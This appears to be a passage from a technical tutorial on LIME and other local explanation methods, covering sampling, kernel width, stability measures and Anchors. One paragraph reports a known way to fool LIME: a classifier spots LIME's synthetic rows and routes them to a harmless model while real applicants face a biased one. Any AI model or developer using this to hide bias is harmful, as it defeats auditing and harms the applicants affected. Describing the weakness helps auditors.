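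5. **Select features.** By default, LIME keeps the ten features with the largest weights in a first fit. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds them one at a time instead.
6. **Fit the surrogate.** LIME fits a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to the 0s and 1s.

For the bank's formula, 20 + 10·x1, LIME assigns a weight of about 18.4 days to "loan amount above 0.67" and about 0 to monthly repayment. The loan weight is the difference between the model's average prediction for rows in the applicant's loan bin, 33.8 days, and its average for rows in the other three bins, 15.4 days.

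Users can turn off the bins and keep the features as plain numbers. LIME then draws each feature from a bell curve centred on its average in the training data. The `sample_around_instance` setting centres the curve on the applicant's value instead, but it is off by default and has no effect while the bins are on. LIME also selects features differently, ranking them by their weight times the applicant's standardised value. If there are more than ten features, one on which the applicant is exactly average scores 0 and drops out, even if the model relies on it heavily.

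### How local are the defaults?

With quartile bins, a random row differs from the input in three quarters of its features on average. A row with that many differences gets a weight of exp(−0.75/1.125) = 0.51, regardless of the number of features, because the squared kernel width is proportional to that number. A row that matches the input in every feature has a weight of 1, and one that matches in none still has a weight of 0.41. These weights follow LIME's code, which takes a square root in the kernel. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides from Munich, omits the square root, which would give 0.26 instead of 0.51.

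With ten features, only about one row in a million matches the input in every bin, so a sample of 5,000 will almost never contain a match other than the input itself. The weighting barely compensates for this, raising the average share of matching features from 25% to 27%.

Turning off the bins doesn't make the default local either. If the features are standardised, the weighted rows are centred on the input's values divided by 1 + w². For the declined applicant, the centre is at 0.94 in both features instead of 2. With ten features it would be at 0.30, and the surrogate would mostly describe how the model treats average applicants. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) similarly conclude in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width "cannot be regarded as truly local".

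### Rows with incompatible values

LIME draws each feature separately, so its rows don't preserve the correlations in the training data, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. In the bank's case, one row in eight combines a top-quartile loan with a bottom-quartile repayment or the reverse, while fewer than one real applicant in 50,000 does. These rows differ from the declined applicant in only one bin, so they get a weight of 0.64. A realistic row with an average loan and an average repayment differs in both bins and gets only 0.41.

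Such rows can reverse an explanation. For an applicant with both features at 0.3, we can compare the earlier models f = x1 and g, which adds 5 when the two features differ by more than 1.

| | LIME's weight for loan amount | LIME's weight for monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.4 | 0 |
| g | −0.6 | −1.1 |

For almost all real applicants, g rises with the loan amount and doesn't depend on the repayment, yet LIME gives both features negative weights. In LIME's rows, a loan amount or repayment in one of the middle bins is less likely to be far from the other feature's value, so these rows get the extra 5 less often, and LIME attributes the difference to the bin.

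*LIME Pitfalls* describes how a developer could exploit LIME's sampling to hide a biased model. The developer trains a classifier to recognise LIME's artificial rows, then sends those rows to a harmless model and real applicants to the biased one, so LIME explains the harmless model. In the slides' example, the biased model uses features related to gender, such as the length of parental leave.

### What LIME recovers from a linear model

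Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what tabular LIME returns when the number of rows is large and the ridge penalty is negligible, as it usually is with the default settings. For a linear model, the weight of feature j is

LIME's weight = λⱼ × ( mean of the input's bin − average mean of the other bins )

where λⱼ is the feature's weight in the model and the means are those of the values LIME draws in each bin. This is reassuring in two ways. The result is proportional to the model's own weight, and a feature that the model ignores gets 0. They proved the second property for non-linear models as well. The kernel width doesn't appear in the formula, so it makes no difference for a linear model.

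The choice of bins strongly affects the weights. For an applicant with a loan amount of 0.1, loan amount gets a weight of 4.4 days with quartiles and 1.4 with deciles, which LIME also offers. With five equal bins, the applicant falls in the middle one, whose mean equals the average of the other four, so the weight is exactly 0. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this cancellation on a linear model with ten features. Changing from four bins to five reduced all ten weights to nearly zero, although the model and input stayed the same.

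Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that a poor choice of kernel width alone could also make an important feature disappear. But that analysis used a simplified version of LIME, and the later paper shows that with the default weights, the width can't cancel a feature of a linear model.

Inputs that fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. An applicant with a loan amount of 0.7 has a prediction of 27 days and is approved, but LIME attributes 18.4 days to the loan amount, the same as for the applicant with a prediction of 40 days. At a loan amount of 0.65, just across the bin's edge, the weight is 4.4 days.

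The problem is worse if LIME explains the decision instead of the number of days. The bank declines applicants with a loan amount above 1, so the top bin contains both approved and declined applicants. About 80% of the values that LIME draws in this bin are above 1. For the approved applicant at 0.7, LIME therefore reports that the loan amount adds 0.80 to the score for "decline", although the model's score is 0. Decision trees change abruptly like this at every split, and Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's explanations of them contained misleading artefacts.

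### Kernel width when the model is not linear

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a U-shaped one:

predicted days late = 20 + 10·(x1 − 1)²

The model predicts 30 days for an applicant with both features at 2. Near this applicant, each extra unit of loan size raises the prediction by 20 days. The table gives the average slope LIME finds without bins, using 5,000 rows centred on the average applicant. R² is the share of the weighted variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

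| Kernel width | Slope without the ridge penalty | Slope with LIME's default penalty | R² with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 0.77 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.30 |
| 1.06 (default) | −1.2 | −1.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −12.0 | −12.0 | 0.47 |

At the default width, a larger loan slightly lowers the prediction in LIME's explanation. The weighted rows are centred at 0.94, near the bottom of the U, where the slope is close to zero. A wider kernel moves the centre farther along the other side of the U. With a very narrow kernel, so few rows are near the applicant that the 5,000 weights add up to only about 1, so the penalty outweighs the data and pulls the slope towards zero.

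Kopper, in *LIME and Neighborhood*, found a similar reversal with a random forest trained on a wave-shaped relationship. Near the chosen input, the forest's predictions fell with a slope of about −4.5. LIME recovered this slope with a kernel width of 0.08, but returned +0.64 on average with a width of 2. In another simulation, one feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect above it. LIME found the right local slope only for widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Larger widths gave the average of the two slopes, and smaller ones gave results that varied widely between runs. The usable range was narrower when the relationship had more bends.

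Kopper therefore recommends the smallest width that gives stable weights. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width and consider the default satisfactory, even though the sign of a weight also changed with the width in their experiment on wine data. The advice differs partly because Garreau and von Luxburg studied LIME with bins, where a narrow kernel can't reveal a local slope. The surrogate treats all values in the input's bin as the same, so it can only compare this bin with the others. When the kernel is very narrow, rows in the other bins have almost no weight, and the comparison fails.

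With bins and a very large width, LIME's weight becomes

p/(p − 1) × ( average prediction in the input's bin − average prediction overall )

for p bins. This is close to a partial dependence plot read at the input's bin, so a large width gives a stable answer to a question about the whole model. Kopper's rule is the better one for a user who wants to know how the model behaves near a particular applicant, but it requires plain numbers instead of bins.

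### A boundary that LIME's line misses

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, tested LIME on the half-moons dataset, which has two features and two classes shaped like interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest on it and plotted the line where LIME's surrogate switches from one class to the other. For three inputs, the lines had similar slopes and followed the overall division between the crescents, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input. Near one of them, the boundary sloped down while LIME's line sloped up.

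Some features matter almost everywhere and others only in a small region. In a decision tree, for example, a split near the root affects most inputs, while a split near a leaf affects few. If the surrogate learns from rows drawn across the whole dataset, the widespread effects can hide the local ones that determined the prediction being explained.

Laugel's team proposed a different sampling method, which searches in growing spheres around the input until it finds a point that the model puts in the other class. It then draws rows evenly around that point and fits the surrogate to them. The team scored each surrogate by how accurately it predicted the model's class for new points close to the input, with 1 as a perfect score.

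| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, reduced width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Laugel and colleagues conclude that reducing the kernel width is not enough. Results on four of the five datasets support this conclusion, but the half-moons average doesn't really support it, because the reduced width scores almost as well there as their own method.

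Sampling at the boundary suits someone who wants to know what would change the decision. It is less suited to explaining a predicted number, because the model may behave differently at the boundary than at the input. The method can also sample where there is little data. For the declined applicant and the bank's original formula, the nearest boundary point has a loan amount of 1 and a repayment of 2, a gap that almost no real applicants have.

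### Checking a LIME explanation

The first check is to compare the surrogate's output at the input, which LIME returns as `local_pred`, with the model's own prediction. *LIME Pitfalls* gives an example from credit data. A random forest gave one applicant a probability of 0.143, while a linear surrogate with three features (age, checking account and duration) gave 0.283. An additive surrogate, which fits a curve to each of nine features and adds them up, gave 0.148. The slides present this as a trade-off between accuracy and a short explanation. But the second surrogate has curves as well as more features, so the example doesn't show which of these brought it closer to the forest's prediction.

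Binning makes some mismatch between the surrogate and the formula unavoidable. For the bank's original formula, the surrogate outputs 33.8 days for every applicant in the top loan bin, including the one for whom the formula predicts 27 days and the one for whom it predicts 40.

LIME also returns the weighted R². A low value is a warning, but what counts as low depends on the settings. For the bank's linear formula, R² is only 0.64 with the default bins, because the 0s and 1s don't record where in a bin a value lies. A high value doesn't prove that the explanation is good. Kopper notes that with a tiny kernel, the linear model can fit well just because the kernel covers little more than the input itself.

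Using both checks is best, since each can miss an error that the other catches. In the U-shaped example, a width of 2 gives an R² of 0.47, higher than the 0.30 at a width of 0.75, but the slope has the wrong sign. The first check exposes this error because the surrogate predicts about 12 days at the input, while the model predicts 30. At a width of 0.1, the surrogate's prediction is within half a day of the model's, and only the R² of 0.02 indicates that the slope is useless.

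Running LIME at about ten kernel widths, from about 0.1 to several times the default, and plotting each feature's weight with its R² can reveal problems that don't show up at a single setting. If a weight changes sign, as it does between 0.75 and 1.06 in the table, a statement such as "a larger loan lowers the prediction" is true only at some scales, so the explanation needs to include the scale. With bins, repeating the run with deciles is also useful, because varying the width can't reveal a weight that the bins have cancelled.

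None of these checks measures whether the rows are realistic. To test this, one can save the rows LIME passes to the prediction function and run the classifier test for extrapolation on them. One can also compare the surrogate with the model on the real cases nearest to the input. If the surrogate fits LIME's rows well but the real cases badly, it describes the model's behaviour on inputs that don't occur.

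### Repairing the sampling

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) builds the weighting into the sampling. LIME draws rows widely and then gives the distant ones little weight, whereas GLIME draws most of its rows close to the input and weights them all equally. The method was developed mainly for images, which LIME divides into segments before blanking out a random half of them. At LIME's default kernel width for images, 0.25, a picture with 20 segments has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ when half are missing and about 10⁻⁷ when one is missing. With sample weights this small, the ridge penalty dominates the fit and shrinks the surrogate's coefficients towards zero. On photographs from ImageNet, the R² of LIME's surrogates was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher.

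The default settings for tables have the opposite problem, since the weights never fall below 0.41. Tiny weights become a problem for tables only when a user turns off the bins and narrows the kernel to make the explanation local, as happened at a width of 0.1 in the U-shaped example.

GLIME's other change, centring the rows on the input, matters more for tables. If the rows are centred on the applicant at 2, the fitted slope for the U-shaped formula is 20 at any width, ignoring the penalty's effect. This holds because the formula is a parabola, and a more irregular curve would still need a narrow kernel. LIME can also centre the rows on the input, with the bins off and `sample_around_instance` on. At a width of 0.2, it then returns a slope of 17.6 with 5,000 rows and 19.7 with 50,000.

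A narrow kernel also reduces extrapolation, even though LIME still draws the features separately. At the default width, 36% of the total weight goes to rows in which loan amount and repayment differ by more than 0.95, a gap that almost no real applicants have. At a width of 0.2, the share is below 0.1%. But this approach fails when there are many features. With ten features, the 5,000 weights would add up to only about 0.0004, so a user would have to draw the rows close to the input instead, as GLIME does.

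Other variants learn from the data which rows are realistic. DLIME groups the training data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real rows from the input's cluster. GMM-LIME models the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and draws new rows from the one that contains the input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares these and other variants on eight tabular datasets, with a neural network as the model. It also tests its own variant, NDT-LIME, which replaces the linear surrogate with a decision tree with gradual instead of abrupt splits. The table gives the average R² on perturbed rows for four of the datasets.

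| Variant | Breast cancer | California housing | Diabetes | Ames housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.527 | 0.297 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| GLIME | 0.825 | 0.465 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| DLIME | 0.435 | 0.260 | 0.760 | 0.751 |
| GMM-LIME | 0.621 | 0.295 | 0.775 | 0.798 |
| NDT-LIME | 0.785 | 0.960 | 0.920 | 0.713 |

No variant did best on every dataset. GLIME beat plain LIME on all eight and came first on two. NDT-LIME came first on the other six but scored below plain LIME on Ames housing, and GMM-LIME scored below plain LIME on seven of the eight. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured the fit on perturbed rows, so the scores didn't reward a method for using more realistic ones. The results therefore don't prove that fitting a sampler to the data is a mistake.

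Plain LIME's R² ranged from 0.24 to 0.89 across the eight datasets, although its explanations hardly changed when Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the runs. They attribute this consistency to the rigidity of the linear surrogate. When they added hidden layers to the network, LIME's R² often fell below 0.2.

Shrestha and colleagues changed both LIME's sampling and its surrogate, so the two effects can be compared. They tested LIME, LEMON and their own HF-LIME on five datasets with six kernel widths. LEMON, an earlier variant, keeps LIME's linear surrogate but draws rows from a sphere around the input, and its average error was 47% lower than LIME's. HF-LIME uses the same sampling as LEMON with a surrogate made of connected straight pieces, and its error was 65% lower than LIME's. For a random forest trained on wine data, the errors at the default width were 0.376 for LIME, 0.124 for LEMON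 and 0.065 for HF-LIME.

Most of the improvement therefore came from the sampling. But the test favours the two newer methods, LEMON and HF-LIME, because Shrestha's team drew the test rows from the same kind of sphere that these methods learn from. A sphere also does not account for correlations between features, so a large one contains many unrealistic rows. *ABLE* (2025) instead builds its local models from pairs of adversarial points.

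A more flexible surrogate is also harder to read. A linear surrogate gives the applicant one number per feature. HF-LIME's surrogate can give a feature several slopes, each for a different range of values, and has to combine them to produce a single number. For the U-shaped formula, the separate slopes would be more informative because the prediction falls until the loan amount reaches 1 and then rises.

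## Stability: when explanations change and predictions do not

Most versions of LIME draw their rows at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons for the same decision. The reasons can also differ between two nearly identical applicants, or between two equally accurate models that make the same prediction. These problems have different causes and need different measures.

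| What differs | What stays the same | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's random draws | Model and input | Overlap of the top features |
| The input, very slightly | Model | Local Lipschitz ratio |
| The model, after retraining on the same data | Input | Rank correlation between feature rankings |

The usual measure of overlap between two feature lists is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two top-five lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 0.43. The index ignores order, so a list still scores 1 against a copy with its first and last features swapped.

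For nearby inputs, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz ratio. If e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, then

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where the maximum is over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. A ratio of 50 means that for some neighbour, the explanation changes 50 times as much as the input does. No single value is right for every use, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only compare tools with each other.

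Spearman's rank correlation between two models' feature rankings is 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in a feature's rank and n is the number of features. With ten features, swapping the first and second only lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.99, although the applicant now gets a different main reason. It also helps to report how often the top feature changes.

### Why LIME's weights vary between runs

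LIME estimates its weights from a finite random sample, so they have sampling error. The model always gives the same output for the same row, but the weights vary between runs because the surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly and each sample contains a different part of the misfit. With unbinned numbers and no ridge penalty, a surrogate fits the bank's formula perfectly, and every run returns weights of 10 and 0. With the default bins, the loan weight of 18.4 days has a standard deviation of about 0.2 days. This variation is harmless because the other weight is close to 0.

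Sampling error matters more when effects are similar. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, give the example x1 + 0.75·x2 + 0.70·x3, with independent, standardised features. They choose LIME's features with a Lasso, which adds one at a time, each time taking the feature most strongly associated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Once x1 is in, the associations are 0.75 for x2 and 0.70 for x3. A sample of n rows estimates this gap of 0.05 with a standard error of about 1.8/√n, so the probability that x3 enters first is

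P(swap) = Φ(−0.05·√n / 1.8)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

| Rows | Standard error of the gap | Wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 39% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 19% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Zhou and colleagues saw the wrong order in roughly 20% of runs with 1,000 rows, as the formula predicts. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so ordering two effects equally reliably when the gap between them is half as large takes four times as many rows. No sample size will settle the order of two exactly equal effects, because they have no correct order.

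With more features, more pairs of features have similar importances. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) showed this in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* with simulated importances between 0 and 0.4. As they added features within that range, fewer of the top positions in the ranking were reliable.

### How much repeated runs differ

In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times on one patient from each of three medical datasets, with two models per dataset. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. One patient per setting is very little evidence, but the neural networks' explanations were less stable on all three datasets.

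Zhou and colleagues tested 50 cases from each of two datasets, with 20 runs per case and 1,000 rows per run. For a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 30 features, the lists of the top five features had an average overlap of 0.80. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, or 600 features, the overlap was 0.34. At that overlap, two lists typically share only two or three features.

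*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) presents two indices for credit scoring, each ranging from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) is based on how often the 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's weight overlap between two runs. Visani's team trained a boosted-tree model on loan data from Italian lenders and ran LIME ten times on a customer whom the model correctly classed as a good payer. Both indices were high with a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, and low with poorly chosen values.

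A low CSI means that LIME's weights vary more than the regression formula predicts. The CSI can be high even when the weights are imprecise, because small samples also give wide confidence intervals. If the intervals have the right width, two of them overlap about 99.4% of the time, however few rows LIME uses.

LIME is still less stable than SHAP in recent measurements. Conti and colleagues ran each tool 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, and counted the top features whose attribution ranges were clearly separate. With a random forest, SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's for every input on two datasets, and for 96% and 74% of inputs on the other two. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than KernelSHAP on census data, even with 5,000 rows. *Causal Explanations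 of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applies the VSI to models of business processes and finds that LIME's stability tends to fall as the recorded sequences get longer.

### Stabilised versions of LIME

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME tests whether the sample is large enough each time it adds a feature. It accepts the leading feature only if its lead over the runner-up exceeds z·√(2σ²/n), where σ/√n is the standard error of the lead and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have sampling error too. In the example above, a lead of 0.05 requires about 7,000 rows. If the test fails, S-LIME draws more rows and starts again, up to a limit.

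S-LIME raised the top-five overlap from 0.80 to 0.84 on the breast cancer data, with a limit of 10,000 rows, and from 0.34 to 0.99 on the sepsis data, with a limit of 100,000. Plain LIME had only 1,000 rows in these tests, a fifth of its default, so the gains mainly show the value of a larger sample. S-LIME adds a way to decide how large the sample must be.

Bayesian versions of LIME treat each weight as uncertain. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) combines LIME's estimate with a prior, a guess made before the run, for example from explanations of similar inputs. In the simplest case, with one standardised feature and equally weighted rows, the prior's share of the result is r/(r + n), where n is the number of sampled rows and r is the number of rows the prior counts for. If both are 200, the prior's share is half and the variation between runs halves. But if the prior is 0 and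 the true weight is 10, the result is about 5 every time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior could make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad". Without an informative prior, their method was no more consistent than LIME.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, instead report an interval around each weight. They tested 95% intervals from 100 rows against weights computed from 10,000. On two tabular datasets, the intervals contained the larger sample's weight 95.5% and 96.9% of the time for their version of LIME, but only 87.9% and 89.6% for their version of SHAP. They also estimate how many more rows LIME needs:

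G = 4s² / ( π · (W/z)² ) − S

Here S is the number of rows so far, s² is the surrogate's weighted squared error, π is the average row weight, W is the desired margin on either side of the feature's weight, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If s² is 0.04 and π is 0.5, a margin of 0.02 requires about 3,070 rows in total.

Slack's team report that their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. The likely reason is their sampling method, which favours rows where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. The intervals around the weights can't be the reason, because they are centred on the weights LIME itself gives for the same rows. The intervals also cover only sampling error. If a straight line fits the model badly, a larger sample gives a narrower interval around a misleading weight.

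Zafar and Khan's DLIME uses clusters of real rows instead of random draws, so its Jaccard distance was necessarily 0 in every test. *ITL-LIME* (2025), whose method also uses real rows, reports one comparison in which the overlap was 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME, and 1 for both DLIME and its own method.

A deterministic tool can still be wrong. For example, a tool that gave every applicant the explanation "loan amount, 20 days" would be perfectly stable by all three measures. DLIME used two clusters for each dataset, and the hepatitis data had only 64 training patients, so the smaller cluster had at most 32 patients for about 20 features. A few different patients could have changed the explanation considerably, but repeated runs would never show this. Fixing LIME's random seed has the same problem, because every run repeats the errors of one sample.

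An explanation's stability is different from its accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three tools on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide correct attributions for comparison. LIME's explanations were the least stable but also the closest to the correct ones. Visani and colleagues caution that repeated LIME runs can produce consistent explanations that do not match the model.

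### Nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on standard datasets and searched around each test input for the neighbour with the highest Lipschitz ratio. In the Boston housing data, they found pairs of almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations from LIME and SHAP. In a two-feature example, both tools gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a neural network.

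Random draws can distort this measure. Two LIME runs on the declined applicant typically differ by about 0.4 days, taking both weights together. For two applicants 0.01 apart and in the same bins, this noise alone gives a ratio of about 40, though the ratio would be 0 with unlimited rows. Searching for the highest ratio increases the distortion because it picks out the largest errors. Both explanations should use the same random draws, or each should be an average over many runs.

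Patel replaced people's ages with the midpoint of an age band before the model received them, using six sets of bands, and compared the resulting changes in attribution with the variation between repeated runs. LIME's attribution for age changed by more than its own run-to-run variation in only two of the six cases, while SHAP's did so in all six. Without this comparison, all of LIME's changes might have looked like real effects.

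### When a changing explanation is faithful

Suppose the model itself changes sharply near an input. An accurate explanation must then change too, and a smooth one would hide what the model does. To see this, replace the bank's formula with a V-shaped one:

predicted days late = 20 + 10·|x1 − 1|

The model predicts 20.2 days for applicants with loan amounts of 0.98 and 1.02, but a slightly larger loan lowers one prediction and raises the other. The table compares this reversal with the jump at the edge of LIME's top bin under the original formula.

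| Case | Loan amounts | Predictions | Model's slopes | Explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula, LIME with bins | 0.65 and 0.70 | 26.5 and 27 | 10 and 10 | 4.4 and 18.4 | 280 |
| V-shaped formula, exact slope | 0.98 and 1.02 | 20.2 and 20.2 | −10 and 10 | −10 and 10 | 500 |
| V-shaped formula, smoothed slope | 0.98 and 1.02 | 20.2 and 20.2 | −10 and 10 | −0.3 and 0.3 | 16 |

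The smoothed explanation averages the slope over a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. It has by far the lowest ratio, but it implies that loan amount hardly matters for either applicant, when a change of one unit in either direction would move their predictions by almost 10 days. The exact explanation has the highest ratio and is correct. In the first row, the model's slope is the same for both applicants, so the instability comes from LIME's bins.

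Comparing predictions alone would not separate these cases. Conti and colleagues describe an existing measure, Relative Output Stability, that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output. For the V-shaped formula, the output doesn't change at all, so this measure would treat a correct explanation as infinitely unstable. Slopes have to be part of the comparison:

1. Explain both inputs with the same random draws, or average many runs.
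2. Compare the model's scores, since a predicted class can stay the same while its probability changes a lot.
3. At each input, change one feature at a time by a small, realistic amount and record how the score moves.
4. If the scores and these responses are nearly the same at both inputs but the explanations differ, suspect the tool. If the responses changed in the same way as the explanations, the instability comes from the model.

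The exact slope of a decision tree is zero except at the splits, so the third step needs a change large enough to cross some of them, such as a tenth of a standard deviation. For text, the change can be removing one word at a time.

These checks change the interpretation of some of the evidence. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but changed the explanation remarkably. That explanation was a saliency map, which displays the model's slope for each pixel, so the model's slopes had themselves changed. In Patel's experiment, between 45% and 94% of people had a change in SHAP's attribution for age that was large relative to SHAP's small run-to-run noise, without a change in predicted class. The feature rankings barely changed. Patel also proves that SHAP's result is exactly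 the explanation of the unchanged model at the altered age, compared against a baseline with altered ages. The attribution therefore changed because SHAP was explaining a different comparison.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss this objection and accept that, for debugging, an explanation should include everything that influenced the output, however erratic. For understanding the thing being modelled, they want the explanation to focus on features that matter consistently across similar inputs, which may require it to be more stable than the model. This extra stability makes good sense when the sharp changes are tiny. If a forest's prediction rises in steps of one day for every 0.1 of loan amount, its exact slope is almost always 0, and a smoothed slope of 10 describes it better. With the V-shaped formula, the same smoothing removes the effect that matters. A smoothed explanation should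 therefore come with the distance over which it averages.

The model also limits how stable an explanation can be. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz ratio for a variant of LIME. The bound rises with the model's steepest slope and falls as the perturbations spread out. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves similar guarantees for SHAP and other tools, and these guarantees are stronger for smoother models. If the checks show that the instability comes from the model, training a smoother one is a better remedy than smoothing the explanation.

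### Equally accurate models

Retraining can change an explanation even when the explanation tool has no sampling error, as happened when the bank's formula switched from loan amount to monthly repayment. Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set.

*The Attribution Impossibility* measured this instability by training 50 models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determined the subsets of rows used during training. On a fixed test set, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order, and for the least stable pair the models were about evenly divided over which feature ranked higher. When each model also had its own train-test split, the figure rose to 37%. Changing the split with every seed therefore overstates how much of the instability comes from training.

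Requiring models to be more accurate may not make their explanations more similar. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared image classifiers that differed only in the randomness of their training. The overlap between their attributions was nearly the same whether the comparison included only the most accurate models or slightly less accurate ones too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models can have different SHAP attributions even for cases where they make the same prediction.

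These differences can also be faithful. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a test: when two models have different top features, each should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. The bank's two formulas pass because raising the loan amount by one unit changes the first formula's prediction by 10 days and the second's by 0, while raising the monthly repayment does the reverse. If both formulas had responded equally to both features, the different explanations would have been the tool's error.

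Results from one trained model are also weak evidence that an explanation method works in general. In *CFIRE*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) therefore tested their method on 50 equally good models for each of 14 datasets. A bank can do the same on a smaller scale by retraining its model with, say, 20 random seeds and recording how often each feature ranks first for a given applicant. If loan amount ranks first in 11 models and monthly repayment in 9, the top reason depends on which model the bank kept.

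Averaging explanations across models makes them more stable. In simulations in *The Attribution Impossibility*, averaging over about 25 models brought the relative variation in attributions close to 1%. For the bank's two formulas, the average credits would be 10 days for loan amount and 10 for monthly repayment, which describes neither formula. They would be faithful only if the bank also averaged the predictions and based its decisions on the result, 20 + 5·x1 + 5·x2.

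## What an anchor rule guarantees

An anchor rule specifies which other inputs it applies to, which a list of weights, however stable, does not. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with a sentiment classifier and the sentence "This movie is not bad". LIME gives "not" a positive weight, so a reader might expect the word to make other reviews positive too, although in "not good" it does the opposite. Their 2018 method, Anchors, returns the rule that if a review contains "not" and "bad", the prediction is positive, along with an estimate of how often the rule holds.

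### Precision, coverage and the threshold

In symbols, with f for the model, x for the input, A for a rule that is true of x, and z for a random perturbation, a rule's precision and coverage are

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )
coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

Both depend on how the tool perturbs the data. For tables, it keeps the rule's conditions true and copies all the other features from one randomly chosen row of validation data, so the copied features fit each other but may not fit the features in the rule. For text, the paper describes replacing words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, choosing similar words more often.

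The tool can only estimate whether a rule's precision reaches the required 0.95, because it tries a limited number of perturbations. The method therefore requires

P( precision(A) ≥ 0.95 ) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05 in the paper. Here 1 − δ is the confidence that the true precision is that high. If several rules qualify, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage.

### How the search finds a rule

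There are far too many possible rules to test them all, so the tool builds rules up one condition at a time.

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding one condition that is true of the input, such as "loan amount is in the top tenth".
3. Estimate which candidates have the highest precision, using as few model queries as possible.
4. Keep the best ten and extend each of them in the next round. This is called a beam search, and it means that one bad choice early on doesn't ruin the result.
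5. If a candidate might reach 0.95, keep sampling until it clearly does or clearly doesn't. Of the rules that qualify, remember the one with the largest coverage.
6. Drop any candidate with less coverage than that rule, since extra conditions can only reduce coverage, and stop when no candidates are left.

The third step treats the candidates like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. Each pull is one perturbation, and it pays 1 if the prediction stays the same. An algorithm called KL-LUCB repeatedly samples two candidates, the one with the highest estimate so far and the rival with the highest upper confidence bound. It stops when the rival's upper bound is no more than a small tolerance (0.1 in the paper) above the leader's lower bound. If a share p of n perturbations kept the prediction, the bounds are the lowest and highest values of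 q for which

n × ( p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ) ≤ β

where β sets the confidence level. The simplest choice is β = ln(1/δ), which is about 3 for δ = 0.05.

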